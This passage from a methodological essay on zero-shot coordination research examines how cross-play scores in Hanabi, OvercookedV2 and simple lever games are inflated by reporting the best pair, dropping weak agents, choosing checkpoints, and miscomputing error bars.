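Still, six such runs are less independent than six runs of PPO, because each PPO run starts from random weights and learns everything from the game, while all six runs of GPT-6 Astra start from the same trained model. If that model tends to send cooks clockwise around a counter, all six programs may do so, and their cross-play score will benefit much as it would from an agreed tie-breaking network. Rewording the prompt doesn't remove this dependence. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge from pretraining may help, and point out that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean.

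Programs written by the same model don't always agree. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen where partners must form a convention during play, programs written by Claude Opus 5 averaged 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play with each other. The best earlier method scored 23 in cross-play in that kitchen.

Pairing programs written by different models is a stricter test. In every tested configuration of OvercookedV2 and Yokai, cross-play between models beat the best earlier inter-seed score. The best combination was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, which come from different companies. Their training texts presumably overlap a great deal, so even this pair is not fully independent.

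Chirra and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens. Both Claude models named all six, but no model could reproduce a layout exactly. In two kitchens that the researchers designed, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in inter-seed cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for PPO self-play. Memorised layouts can't explain those scores, but shared habits still could. Such habits are a legitimate advantage for someone whose partners will use the same few models.

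### Bots that play like people

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used two kinds of stand-in for human partners. The first was a pair of bots that other researchers had trained on records of over 147,000 games between people. The second was Will-Hanabi, a community developer's program that follows the H-group conventions, a written set of rules that human players often agree on before a game. In the table, "H-group" means the coding agent had a description of these conventions.

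| Method | Inter-seed cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, weak entropy bonus | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, high entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6, built on PPO | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, H-group | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
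| Hybrid of PPO and GPT-6 Astra's program, H-group | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy PPO scores 0.67 points higher than level-4 off-belief learning in inter-seed cross-play, but about eight points lower when paired with the bots trained on human games. Anyone who chose a partner for people by inter-seed score would probably have chosen the wrong one. The stronger entropy bonus raised the inter-seed score by almost nine points but did not improve the score with these bots.

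The theory behind the method makes this less surprising. Forkel and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of training, that a strong enough entropy bonus leads every run to the same policy, wherever it starts. But that policy need not be one that people use.

The same table raises a problem for the one-sided score. Level 5 of off-belief learning scored 1.0 with Lucas and Allen's self-play agents, yet level 4 scores 19.70 with bots that imitate people. A partner from a different method is not necessarily a better substitute for a person than a partner from the same method. Self-play agents have odd private conventions, and an agent's failure to understand them may be weak evidence of a failure to understand people.

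Off-belief learning's success with these bots varies between versions. The level-6 version, which uses a different underlying algorithm, has a slightly higher inter-seed score but scores almost five points lower with the bots.

The hybrid shows most clearly how little the inter-seed score can reveal. It is high-entropy PPO with an extra penalty for departing from the moves that GPT-6 Astra's program would make. The penalty lowers the inter-seed score by 0.29 points but raises the score with the human-trained bots by ten. However, the H-group rows are not strictly zero-shot coordination, because the agents know in advance which conventions Will-Hanabi follows.

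The results differ even between the two kinds of human stand-in. Without a description of the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs do about as well as level-4 off-belief learning when paired with the bots trained on human games. When paired with Will-Hanabi, the programs score 14.87 and off-belief learning scores 5.19. Whether a program plays well with people may therefore depend on who those people are and what they agreed beforehand.

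Wang and colleagues doubt, based on Overcooked, that imitation bots capture the variety of human play. The Hanabi bots may capture it better because they learned from so many games, but they score 23.80 with each other, so they may represent strong, consistent players better than beginners. Trials with people, such as the one Hu and colleagues ran in 2020, avoid this problem but are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a method.

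## Why the best pair overstates the typical pair

After filling in the matrix, researchers still have to decide which score to report. The best-pair score has some appeal because it is a real result that anyone with the two agents can reproduce. But in the invented matrix of runs A, B and C, the best pair scores 21, while the average across pairs is 12.

The highest of several cross-play scores is above their average unless all the scores are equal. If a method's reported score of 21 comes from its best pair, a reader who expects about 21 from two new agents trained with that method will usually expect too much.

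The error also tends to grow with the pool. A new agent cannot lower the best-pair score, because all the old pairs are still there, but it may raise it. And the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents:

number of pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Five agents form 10 pairs, 12 form 66 and 25 form 300, so the best score tends to rise as agents are added. Also choosing which agent takes which role doubles the number of scores to pick from. In the invented matrix, this would raise the headline score from 21 to 22, the score with A in the first role and C in the second. Extra runs make the all-pairs average more precise but don't tend to raise or lower it.

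### How seven runs can reverse a ranking

In the lever game, each self-play run settles on one of nine good levers at random. The best pair therefore scores 1.0 if any two runs chose the same lever, and 0 if all the choices differ. This is the birthday problem with nine days in the year. For n runs, up to nine:

expected best-pair score = 1 − [9 × 8 × … × (10 − n)] / 9ⁿ

| Self-play runs | Pairs | Expected score of the average pair | Expected score of the best pair |
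|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Agents trained with Other-Play all pull the tenth lever, so every pair of them scores 0.9, including the best. The average pair scores 0.9 with Other-Play and 0.11 with self-play. But with seven or more training runs, self-play has the higher expected score for the best pair. With ten runs, its best pair always scores higher, because at least two runs must choose the same one of the other nine levers.

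The best pair's expected score passes 0.9 at seven runs, but a single experiment can produce the wrong ranking with fewer. Its best pair scores either 0 or 1.0, so self-play training beats Other-Play whenever any two runs agree. With four runs, this happens in 54% of experiments.

Two runs that chose the same lever play together exactly as one agent plays with its copy. A larger pool is more likely to contain such a pair, so the best-pair score rises towards the self-play score, which cross-play was supposed to replace.

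The reversal takes even fewer runs in the pet game, where Alice can signal with a light or lose 5 points by removing the barrier. Lucas and Allen trained ten agents on this game for each of several versions of Any-Play. In the baseline version, which is essentially ordinary self-play, each run settles on one of two light codes. Agents with the same code earn 10 points together and agents with opposite codes lose 10, so the matrix looks like a checkerboard. Any three runs include two with the same code, so the best pair always earns 10 once there are at least three runs. If both codes are equally likely, the expected score of a randomly chosen pair is zero.

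The robust policy is to remove the barrier every time and ignore the light, which earns 5 with any partner who does the same. Lucas and Allen got this result from every pair when Any-Play's random number had four possible values. They tried one to six values, and only with four did every pair score the same. A researcher who chose the setting by its best pair would have preferred the baseline's 10 to the robust policy's 5 and concluded that Any-Play did not help.

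Something similar could happen in OvercookedV2. In the Grounded Coordination Simple kitchen, Chirra and colleagues report that agents trained by self-play score 154 with their own partners and average −55 in cross-play, with a standard deviation of 124. GPT-6 Astra's programs average 137 in cross-play, with a standard deviation of 1. If these standard deviations describe the spread between pairs, the self-play figures are consistent with about a quarter of the pairs scoring 154, as well as agents do with their own partners, and the rest scoring about −129. The real scores surely don't split so neatly. But if even one of the 45 self-play pairs scored close to 154, it would beat the best pair of Astra's programs, which cannot be far above 140 with so little spread, even though the self-play average is 192 points lower.

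In these examples, the method with the lower average also has the more varied pairs. This is common in practice, because agents that depend on private conventions do well with the few partners who share them and badly with everyone else. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues report a standard error of 2.13 points for the cross-play score of PPO with the weak entropy bonus and 0.02 with the high bonus, from four agents each. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) compares ten ordinary PPO agents in Hanabi with ten from SRPO, a method that trains agents to be risk-averse. The PPO agents' scores fell further in cross-play and varied more. Reporting the best pair therefore adds most to the scores of methods that depend on private conventions, the weakness cross-play is meant to reveal.

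Reporting only the best pair can also hide a difference without reversing it. In the pool that Hu and colleagues trained with SAD and Other-Play, the three agents with the simplest network cooperate almost perfectly, but they form only 3 of the 66 pairs. Reporting the best pair would have given a score close to 24, the method's self-play score, instead of the average of 15.32. The version with the added side task averages 22.07, and its best pair could hardly score much above 24 either, so the gap of nearly seven points between the averages would have disappeared.

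Comparing methods by their best pairs is even more misleading when the pools differ in size. Lucas and Allen had 25 SAD agents but only five trained with off-belief learning, which gives 300 SAD pairs and 10 off-belief learning pairs. Suppose two such methods had the same average and spread, and that the pairs' scores were independent and followed a bell curve. The best of 300 pairs would still score about 1.3 standard deviations higher, on average, than the best of 10, simply because there were more pairs.

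### Real differences and luck

A pair can get the highest score because its agents work well together or because it was dealt easier cards. In the lever game, nothing is dealt, so only how well the agents work together matters. In Hanabi, both factors affect the ranking, and each needs a different remedy.

Real differences between pairs are often large. Yu and colleagues played 10,000 games for every pair of their Hanabi agents and still found that scores varied widely between seeds of the same method. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over 10,000 games has a standard error of 5 / √10,000, or 0.05 points, so luck with the cards cannot explain differences of several points.

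With fewer games, one pair can score highest by luck even when all pairs are equally good. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study the same problem in online experiments, where a company tests several versions of a product and adopts the one with the best result. They use Jensen's inequality to show that, although each version's measured result is right on average, the highest measured result is on average at least as high as the best version's true value. The winner tends to be a version whose measured result was too high by chance.

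Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review with several examples. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Results also depended on the number of bidders, with groups of six or seven losing money and groups of three or four earning part of the predicted profit.

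For pairs that are truly equal, the size of the effect is easy to estimate:

expected excess of the best pair ≈ κ × σ / √G

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single game's score, G is the number of games per pair, and κ is the expected highest value among as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are pairs. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. For the 66 pairs of a 12-agent pool it is about 2.35. With σ = 5, this gives:

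| Games per pair | Standard error of a pair's score | Expected excess of the best of 66 equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The calculation treats the pairs' errors as independent, which is reasonable if every pair plays its own set of shuffled decks. If all pairs play the same decks, an easy set raises every score and gives no pair an advantage, so the excess will probably be smaller.

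Usually the pairs differ in quality and are also lucky or unlucky. Hu and Tang derive a formula for this mixture, which carries over to cross-play if the true scores follow a normal distribution. Let s be the standard deviation of the pairs' true scores and e the standard error of each measured score:

measured lead of the best pair over the average = κ × √(s² + e²)

share of that lead that is real = s² / (s² + e²)

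With s = 2 points and 66 pairs playing 20 games each (which makes e 1.12), the best pair will appear to lead the average by 5.4 points. About 76% of this lead, or 4.1 points, is real, and the other 1.3 points are luck. Luck adds less here than the 2.6 points in the table because real differences now mostly determine which pair scores highest.

With 10,000 games per pair, luck has almost no effect on the scores, and the best pair scores 4.7 points above the average pair. The best pair's score is accurate for that pair, but as a forecast for a new pair it is 4.7 points too high, and playing more games would not correct this.

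These figures are only a rough guide, because pairs that share an agent don't have independent true scores. Wolski and colleagues also observe that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, which a single bell curve describes badly. The best-pair score then behaves more as it does in the lever game, reaching the top cluster as soon as the pool contains one pair from it and staying there as the pool grows.

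Replaying the winning pair on new decks removes the luck from its score. In the 20-game example, a long replay would cut the pair's measured lead from 5.4 points to about 4.1. But the replay doesn't measure how other pairs perform. For example, two lever agents that both chose the third lever will score 1.0 however many more games they play, while two newly trained agents will score 0.11 on average.

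A short replay of the best pair removes the bias on average, but the resulting score is still noisy. Hu and Tang studied language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. When the systems used 16 questions to choose, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Retesting the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

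For a single method, the all-pairs average of the original matrix already estimates how the method will do with new agents. Researchers could estimate the same thing from new runs, paired without looking at their scores first, but this takes more work. New runs are more useful when the highest-scoring pair is a combination that others can train again, such as two methods or two language models.

Chirra and colleagues' best combination, GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, was the highest scoring of the six combinations that four models can form. Each combination's score is an average over 30 pairings of programs, counting both seatings. These averages depend partly on luck, since another six programs from each model would give somewhat different results. If all six combinations were equally good and each average had an independent standard error of 0.2 points, the best score would be about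 0.25 points too high. This overstatement is much smaller than the one from picking the best pair of individual agents. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for this winner, because the same combination came top across the environments they tested.

### When the best pair is the right number

The best pair's score is higher than the average across pairs unless all pairs score the same. Anyone who defends reporting the best pair's score therefore has to argue that readers want something other than a prediction of how a new pair will score.

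The best pair's score is fair evidence of what is possible with a method. Separately trained Hanabi agents scored barely above zero together in 2019, so a single pair with 20 points would have been notable. But the best score is a poor way to compare methods, because it can depend on how many agents were trained. In the lever game, ten runs of self-play training are enough to guarantee a perfect pair, even though the method does nothing to make its agents compatible.

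The other, practical argument for reporting the best pair is that a company with ten trained agents will test all 45 pairs and use the best one, so it has no reason to care about the other 44.

If a company controls both agents, such as two robots for its own warehouse, they will never have to work with other partners, so the score that matters is that of the pair it installs. The company should still test that pair again before promising anyone a result, because a pair chosen for its high score may owe part of that score to luck.

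Berman and colleagues separate three things that such a company might want to know. In the 20-game example, the winning pair's measured score is 1.3 points above its own true score, which matters for predicting how the robots will perform. That measured score is also 0.7 points above the true score of the pair that is actually best, which matters for judging what was achievable. The company loses an average of 0.6 points because it sometimes picks the wrong pair.

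The best correction depends on whether the company cares about choosing the best option or predicting how well the winner will perform. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, taking the option with the highest measured result worked best for choosing. For predicting the winner's performance, the uncorrected result was good enough when the options differed greatly. When they were similar, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure it with another, then swap the parts and average the results.

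However, a company that controls both agents can more easily install two copies of one agent. In the lever game, an agent from a single self-play run scores 1.0 with its copy, while a search through separate runs needs ten to guarantee the same score. A mixed pair is worth looking for mainly when the roles require different skills or when copies of an agent play badly together. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports that agents with low self-play scores did better on average with the rest of the pool than with themselves, but that agents generally played better with themselves than with a random partner.

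The argument fails when someone else supplies the partner. A company that released C because it scored 21 points with A in the invented matrix would get only 3 points if the partner turned out to be B.

In an intermediate case, another party supplies the partner, but the company can test with it in advance. If that partner is a self-play lever agent, at least one of ten new self-play runs will match it with probability 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 0.69. Choosing the matching agent is sensible, and its score is a good forecast as long as the partner stays the same.

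Two companies could exchange agents before release and each keep the one that works best with the other's. This would no longer be zero-shot coordination, though it may well be the best thing to do in practice. A best-pair score assumes that somebody has compared the finished agents and chosen two that work well together, so it leaves out the difficulty the test was designed to measure.

### Best-pair headlines are rare

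Published cross-play research mostly avoids this mistake. None of the studies of Hanabi, Overcooked or Yokai described so far uses its best pair's score as the main result. Lucas and Allen define cross-play as an expected score over independently trained agents, and Yu and colleagues describe the average over several agents as the usual measure. Forkel and colleagues reported their record for two-player Hanabi as a mean over pairs, with its standard error.

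*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* records each agent's best partner and its average score over the whole pool. It uses the best partners to identify which styles of play suit each other. For example, agents that take great risks when playing cards seem to do best with partners who give few hints, because these agents only play a card once they have information about it. Each pair played 400 games, so the standard error of a pair's average score is 0.25 points if single games have a standard deviation of 5. When several partners suit an agent about equally well, which one scores highest will often depend on chance.

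The closest documented case concerns single training runs. Bard and colleagues recommended that researchers who study self-play in Hanabi report the results of their best agent, meaning the run with the highest average score, along with training curves for every run. Their own table of self-play scores follows this rule and lists 22.73 points for the best two-player agent from an actor-critic method, a type of reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment with 50 independent runs of that method, roughly a third of the agents were stuck below 15 points, so another run could score far below 22.73.

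Bard and colleagues justified the rule by noting that the learning process controls all the players in self-play, so the team can agree on everything in advance and may as well use its best policy. For teams of strangers, they recommended pairing the agent with partners from a pool it has never met and reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least 1,000 games for each team.

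## Dropping, filtering and choosing agents before the result is reported

Researchers who report an average over pairs still decide which agents go into it. They may drop a run that looks broken, require a minimum self-play score, choose which saved copy of an agent to test, or try several training settings and keep the best. Each choice can raise the reported score, though usually by less than reporting only the best pair would.

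### The worst of twelve agents

Hu and colleagues reported two cross-play averages for each of their four Hanabi methods, one over all twelve agents and one without the worst agent. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Method | All 12 agents | Without the worst | Dropped agent's average with the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 0.0 |
| SAD, Other-Play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 0.5 |
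| SAD, side task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 0.45 |
| SAD, Other-Play, side task | 22.07 | 22.49 | 20.0 |

Twelve agents give 132 cells off the diagonal. Each agent appears in 22 of them, eleven in each role, so 110 remain without it. For SAD with the side task, this gives:

dropped agent's average = (132 × 17.65 − 110 × 21.09) / 22 ≈ 0.45

With all twelve agents, adding Other-Play to SAD with the side task raises the score by 4.42 points. Dropping the worst agent from each pool reduces the gain to 1.40 points, which removes about two-thirds of the apparent benefit.

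Whether the smaller figure is fairer depends on what was wrong with the dropped agent. If a hardware fault had interrupted its training, its score would be weak evidence about the method, but the self-play scores suggest that nothing like this happened. The twelve agents averaged 24.09 in self-play, with a printed error of 0.03. If that is the standard error across agents, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and no single score among twelve can be more than about 0.4 below the average. The dropped agent must therefore have scored at least about 23.7 with its own copy. It played Hanabi very well with itself but failed with nearly every other agent, which is the failure that cross-play is meant to detect.

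In the pool trained with SAD and Other-Play, the best agent's worst partner used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play swaps colours during training, but swapping them doesn't change a rule that treats all colours alike, so this gap in the method allowed the odd convention to develop. This partner was probably the agent that Hu and colleagues dropped.

So 17.65 is a better forecast than 21.09 for someone who will train one agent with the side task and pair it with another such agent. The forecast is still uncertain because it rests on only twelve agents, one of them odd, and the 95% interval for the true rate of odd agents runs from 0.2% to 38%. If odd agents score 0.45 with everyone and the others average 21.09 with each other, the version with Other-Play would lead by about 1.8 points with one odd run in fifty, and by about 8.4 with one in five.

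Dropping the worst agent from every pool looks even-handed, since the same rule applies to every method. But the rule doesn't help every method equally. For a pool of n agents with average m, whose worst agent averages w:

rise in the average = 2 × (m − w) / (n − 2)

Dropping the worst of twelve agents raises the average cross-play score by a fifth of the gap between that average and the worst agent's own average. The rise is 3.44 points for SAD with the side task and 0.42 for the version that adds Other-Play. Plain SAD gains only 0.50, because its other agents also play poorly with each other. The gain is largest for a method that usually works but occasionally fails badly.

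*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises against excluding a run because its main result was bad. It recommends writing down the grounds for exclusion in advance, such as a crash or a timeout, and reporting how many runs were excluded. Even crashes may belong in the results, since a method that crashes in 5% of runs is worse than its other runs suggest. By this standard, the averages without the worst agent would be poor headline figures, but Hu and colleagues printed them beside the full averages, as the guide recommends when exclusions change a result noticeably. Readers can therefore see how much the results depend on one agent, including the printed error, which falls from 0.69 to 0.18 without it.

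### Filters on self-play scores

A minimum self-play score would not have removed the odd SAD agent, because that agent scored well in self-play using its own conventions.

The threshold that Wolski and colleagues set in Yokai had the narrower purpose of keeping incompetent agents from obscuring the comparison between implementations. In a comparison of methods, a threshold changes the method being scored from "train an agent" to "train an agent, check its self-play score and start again if it is too low". This is a reasonable procedure that anyone can follow, but it takes more training runs. If a third of runs fail the check, a developer needs 1.5 runs on average for each agent that passes. A reader can work this out only if the paper gives the number of rejected runs.

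Picking the run with the highest self-play score is riskier than rejecting the worst, because very high self-play scores can come from private conventions. In a related experiment, Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write programs for the six standard OvercookedV2 kitchens under two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model to maximise the self-play score, then kept the highest-scoring version. In the second, they told it to write a program for unfamiliar partners and choose the final version by its own judgement.

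Under the self-play instruction, more capable models got higher self-play scores, but the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores also grew. Under the other instruction, more capable models got higher cross-play scores. The experiment changed the goal and the selection rule together, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from selection alone. The results still suggest that self-play scores become a worse guide to cross-play as the search for high self-play scores improves.

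### Which saved copy to test

Training usually produces a series of saved copies of an agent, called *checkpoints*, and the last is not always the best. Researchers therefore have to choose one, and luck can affect that choice just as it affects the choice of a best pair.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a way to limit the risk that a checkpoint looks like an improvement because it started from favourable conditions. The risk arises because the agents' scores vary widely and cluster around two values. To find out how many starting conditions a fair test needs, the researchers ran some agents' checkpoints on 100 fixed starting conditions. Whenever the average score rose from one checkpoint to the next, they tested whether the rise could still be distinguished from chance with only ten starting conditions, then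 twenty, and so on. Fifty were enough, and they used those fifty throughout.

This protects against lucky starts but not against a lucky match with a partner. The tests during training also used fixed partners, and a checkpoint that does well in them may suit those partners in particular. For a cross-play score, the final test needs partners that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) shows how much a promising run's result can change when it is measured again. GuanDan is a Chinese card game for two teams of two. The study compared a training variant called Progress-10 with a baseline in five runs, and later repeated the comparison with new games. It also repeated the choice among three checkpoints, using some games to choose a checkpoint and others to measure its performance.

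| Run | Original effect | Direct comparison on new games | Effect when separate games choose and measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.145 | +0.128 | +0.14 |
| 2 | +0.135 | +0.074 | +0.02 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.160 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +0.155 | −0.004 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −0.140 | −0.068 | −0.05 |

Run 4 had the largest original gain, so a paper that reported only its best run would have reported that one, but the gain vanished in both checks. Over all five runs, the average effect falls from +0.034 to −0.006 on new games, and to −0.014 when separate games are used to choose the checkpoint and measure the effect. The original average was already unconvincing, since its 95% interval ran from −0.080 to 0.147. Runs 3 and 5 remain negative in both checks, so the choice of checkpoint cannot explain all the differences between runs.

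*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) takes a different precaution. The researchers trained three runs for each combination of settings. For the winning combination, they found the point in training where the average over the three runs was highest, and kept the middle run's checkpoint from that point instead of the best run's. This is a sensible way to choose a single representative agent. The average at that point may still be slightly too high, because they picked the point for its high average.

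### Fresh runs after tuning

Researchers also choose training settings by their results, and they can correct for this by training again with the chosen setting. Forkel and colleagues tried ten strengths of the entropy bonus in two-player Hanabi, with four runs each. For their main network, a strength of 0.05 gave the highest cross-play score. To avoid selection bias, they trained four new runs at 0.05 and reported the average of those, 24.45, instead of the original score. Four new runs with a second type of network averaged 24.46.

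Playing more games with the original forty agents would have reduced the luck of the cards, but it would not have shown whether the winning setting also had four lucky runs. With the weak bonus of 0.01, the average over four runs has a reported standard error of 1.89 points, so four runs can give a very unreliable estimate of a setting's score.

In this case, the correction was probably small. If ten settings were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.02 points, as reported for the winning strength, the highest average would be about 0.03 points too high, much less than the 0.15 points by which the result beat the previous record. With a standard error of 1.9 points, as for the weak bonus, it would be about 2.9 points too high. Nobody could be sure which case applied before training the fresh runs. The forty tuning runs took over 1,600 hours, at more than 40 hours each,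 and the four fresh runs added only a tenth to that.

Treutlein and colleagues took the same precaution in their lever games. They compared several network sizes while developing their tie-breaking method, then used new random seeds for the final experiments.

The score of 24.45 applies when everyone uses a bonus strength of 0.05. A developer who repeated the whole search might settle on a neighbouring value, but the score would probably change little, because agents with strong and similar bonuses cooperate almost perfectly in this game. In a game where neighbouring settings lead to different conventions, the published setting would have to count as part of the method, and developers who tuned their own could not be sure of a similar score.

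### Two chosen bots and twenty people

The best-known result with human players also involved selection. Hu and colleagues tested two bots, both picked for their cross-play scores. One came from the pool trained with SAD, Other-Play and the side task, and the other was a self-play agent from the earlier SAD release. The 20 participants were members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with each bot and was told nothing about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, and the order of the bots alternated between participants.

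| | Other-Play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games that ended with a third mistake | 45% | 85% |
| Decks with the higher score (2 ties) | 15 | 3 |

The Other-Play bot was clearly the better partner for people like these. The difference of 6.6 points is nearly four times its standard error if the two averages are independent, and a result as lopsided as 15 to 3 would occur by chance about once in 250 trials.

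The trial is weaker evidence about the two methods, because it tested only one agent from each. Using twenty people and twenty decks reduces the uncertainty due to differences between people and between decks, but it cannot show how another agent from the same method would have scored. The bots also came from different training efforts, so Other-Play was not the only difference between them.

Selection probably did not create the Other-Play bot's advantage. Every agent in its pool averaged about 20 or more with the others, so picking the best could not improve much on a typical one. Self-play agents varied far more. The chosen one scored 20.99 in cross-play with partners that differed only in seed, whereas the SAD agents that Hu and colleagues themselves trained averaged 2.52 in their more varied pool. If cross-play scores predict play with people at all, selection helped the self-play agent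 more, and two randomly drawn agents might have differed by more than 6.6 points. This is a guess, since no other agents played in the trial. Twenty games per method, spread over ten agents, would have taken no more of the participants' time and given more information about the methods.

### Choosing alone and choosing together

Picking a bot by its cross-play score can be compatible with zero-shot coordination. In the setting that Treutlein and colleagues describe, each party trains a team and discards all but one agent. A developer can train ten teams before choosing that agent. It can compare their self-play scores, pair them with each other, read their code or reject any that behave strangely. A stranger who uses the same method can do all this separately, with its own runs.

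A choice that depends on how the two developers' agents play together requires access to both sets of agents before the game, so the partners are no longer strangers.

Let B₁ and B₂ be separate batches of K training runs, one per developer, and let s be a rule that picks an agent after looking at one batch only. The two kinds of selection then lead to different scores:

choosing alone = E[ XP( s(B₁), s(B₂) ) ]

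choosing together = E[ highest XP(a, b) with a from B₁ and b from B₂ ]

In the lever game, suppose that two developers each train ten self-play agents and pick one to form a pair. If they pick together, they will almost certainly find two agents that pull the same lever, and the pair will score 1.0. If they pick separately, the pair will score 0.11 on average whatever method they use, because neither developer can predict which of the nine good levers the other will prefer.

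A developer who looks only at its own batch may not notice this. Among ten self-play runs, at least two share a lever, and usually three do. An agent from such a group of three averages 2/9, or 0.22, with the developer's other nine runs. With an agent that a stranger selected the same way, it still scores 0.11. The score used to select an agent is therefore not a fair estimate of its score with outsiders, even if the selection was legitimate.

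The same reasoning applies to the worst of Hu and colleagues' twelve agents. A developer who trained twelve agents with SAD and the side task could find the odd one by pairing them, and would be right not to release it. But the 21.09 comes from eleven agents that were kept because they played well with one another. A fairer way to estimate the score would be to divide the twelve into two groups of six, drop the worst from each group without looking at the other, and then pair agents only across groups. The result should be close to 21 if most runs arrive at compatible conventions, but it could be much lower if the majority in each group settled on a different convention.

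In a recent study by Chirra and colleagues, each coding agent chose its final program alone, because none could measure cross-play during its run. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners and tested its candidate with them, so a single run can include many rejected programs. The published score needs no correction for those rejections, because each of the six runs made its choice separately and the researchers paired only the final programs.

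### How to score "train K, keep one"

Treutlein and colleagues tested a tie-breaking rule for selecting policies in the game with two levers and two rounds. After matching in the first round, some Other-Play agents repeat their choice and others switch, so an agent that repeats fails to match one that switches in the second round. The rule trains K policies and keeps the one that gets the highest score from a fixed random network. With K = 1, it is ordinary Other-Play.

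They trained 320 policies and divided them into ten batches of 32, each standing for one developer. For each K, they applied the rule within every batch and averaged the cross-play scores of the ten remaining agents. They repeated this with 20 different random networks. They did the same in a three-round game with three levers, where one player has an extra task.

| Policies per batch (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
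|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round game, measured | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two-round game, predicted | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three-round game, measured | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

The predicted row assumes that the two plans are equally common and that the network always prefers the same one. A batch then lacks the preferred plan with probability ½ᴷ, and the expected score is:

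½ × (1 − 2 × ½ᴷ)²

The measured 0.48 for K = 4 is above the prediction, but the sample is only ten batches. On average, 0.6 of those ten batches would lack the preferred plan, so it is not surprising if nearly all had it.

Two developers' batches must not share a run, because both developers might then keep the agent from that run, and the pair would be a self-pair. If all developers chose from the same batch, they would all keep the same agent and the result would be its self-play score. Researchers can divide the same runs into batches in many ways and average the results, as long as the two batches in each comparison have no run in common.

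This kind of test takes a lot of computing time. The 320 runs for each lever game were feasible because training for both games took only about three days on a 2017 laptop. In Hanabi, at 40 hours per run, 320 runs would take 12,800 hours. A smaller K reduces the number of runs needed. For example, twelve runs can form six batches of two. Any comparison should also report the number of runs per batch, because a method that trains 32 agents to keep one uses 32 times the computing power of a method that trains one.

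Tie-breaking passes this test only because all ten batches use the same random network, which developers would have to agree on in advance. Of the 20 networks that Treutlein and colleagues tried, four selected repeaters and sixteen selected switchers. If each developer drew its own network, about a fifth would keep repeaters and the rest switchers, and the expected score would be ½ × (2 × 0.2 − 1)², or 0.18, instead of 0.50.

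Some rules need no such agreement. Treutlein and colleagues suggest keeping the type of policy that training produces most often. In the three-round game, the policies fell into four mutually incompatible groups, and the largest contained 44% of them and the next largest 21%. If developers' code produces the groups in similar proportions, about nine in ten developers would find the same group most common after 32 runs each. In the two-round game, the split was 51% to 49%, so this rule would do little better than chance. Developers could instead reason that repeating a choice that worked is the more natural plan in that game.

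## Error bars when each agent appears in many pairs

Even when nobody has picked the agents for their results, the all-pairs average is an estimate of μ, the expected score of two agents trained independently with the same method. Its *standard error* is how far the estimate would typically be from μ if researchers repeated the whole experiment, including the training. The usual calculation treats every cell of the cross-play matrix as an independent sample, which tends to make the standard error much too small.

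In the invented matrix of runs A, B and C, the six off-diagonal cells contain 10, 22, 14, 4, 20 and 2. If these were six independent samples, their average of 12 would have a standard error of 3.3. But agent B plays in four of the six cells, and those four have the lowest scores. A different training run in B's place could have changed all four at once. With S runs, each agent appears in 2/S of the off-diagonal cells.

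Social scientists have the same problem with data about pairs of countries. For example, a change of leadership in one country may affect its relations with every other country in the data (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013, *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*). An analysis that treats the pairs as independent counts that one change many times.

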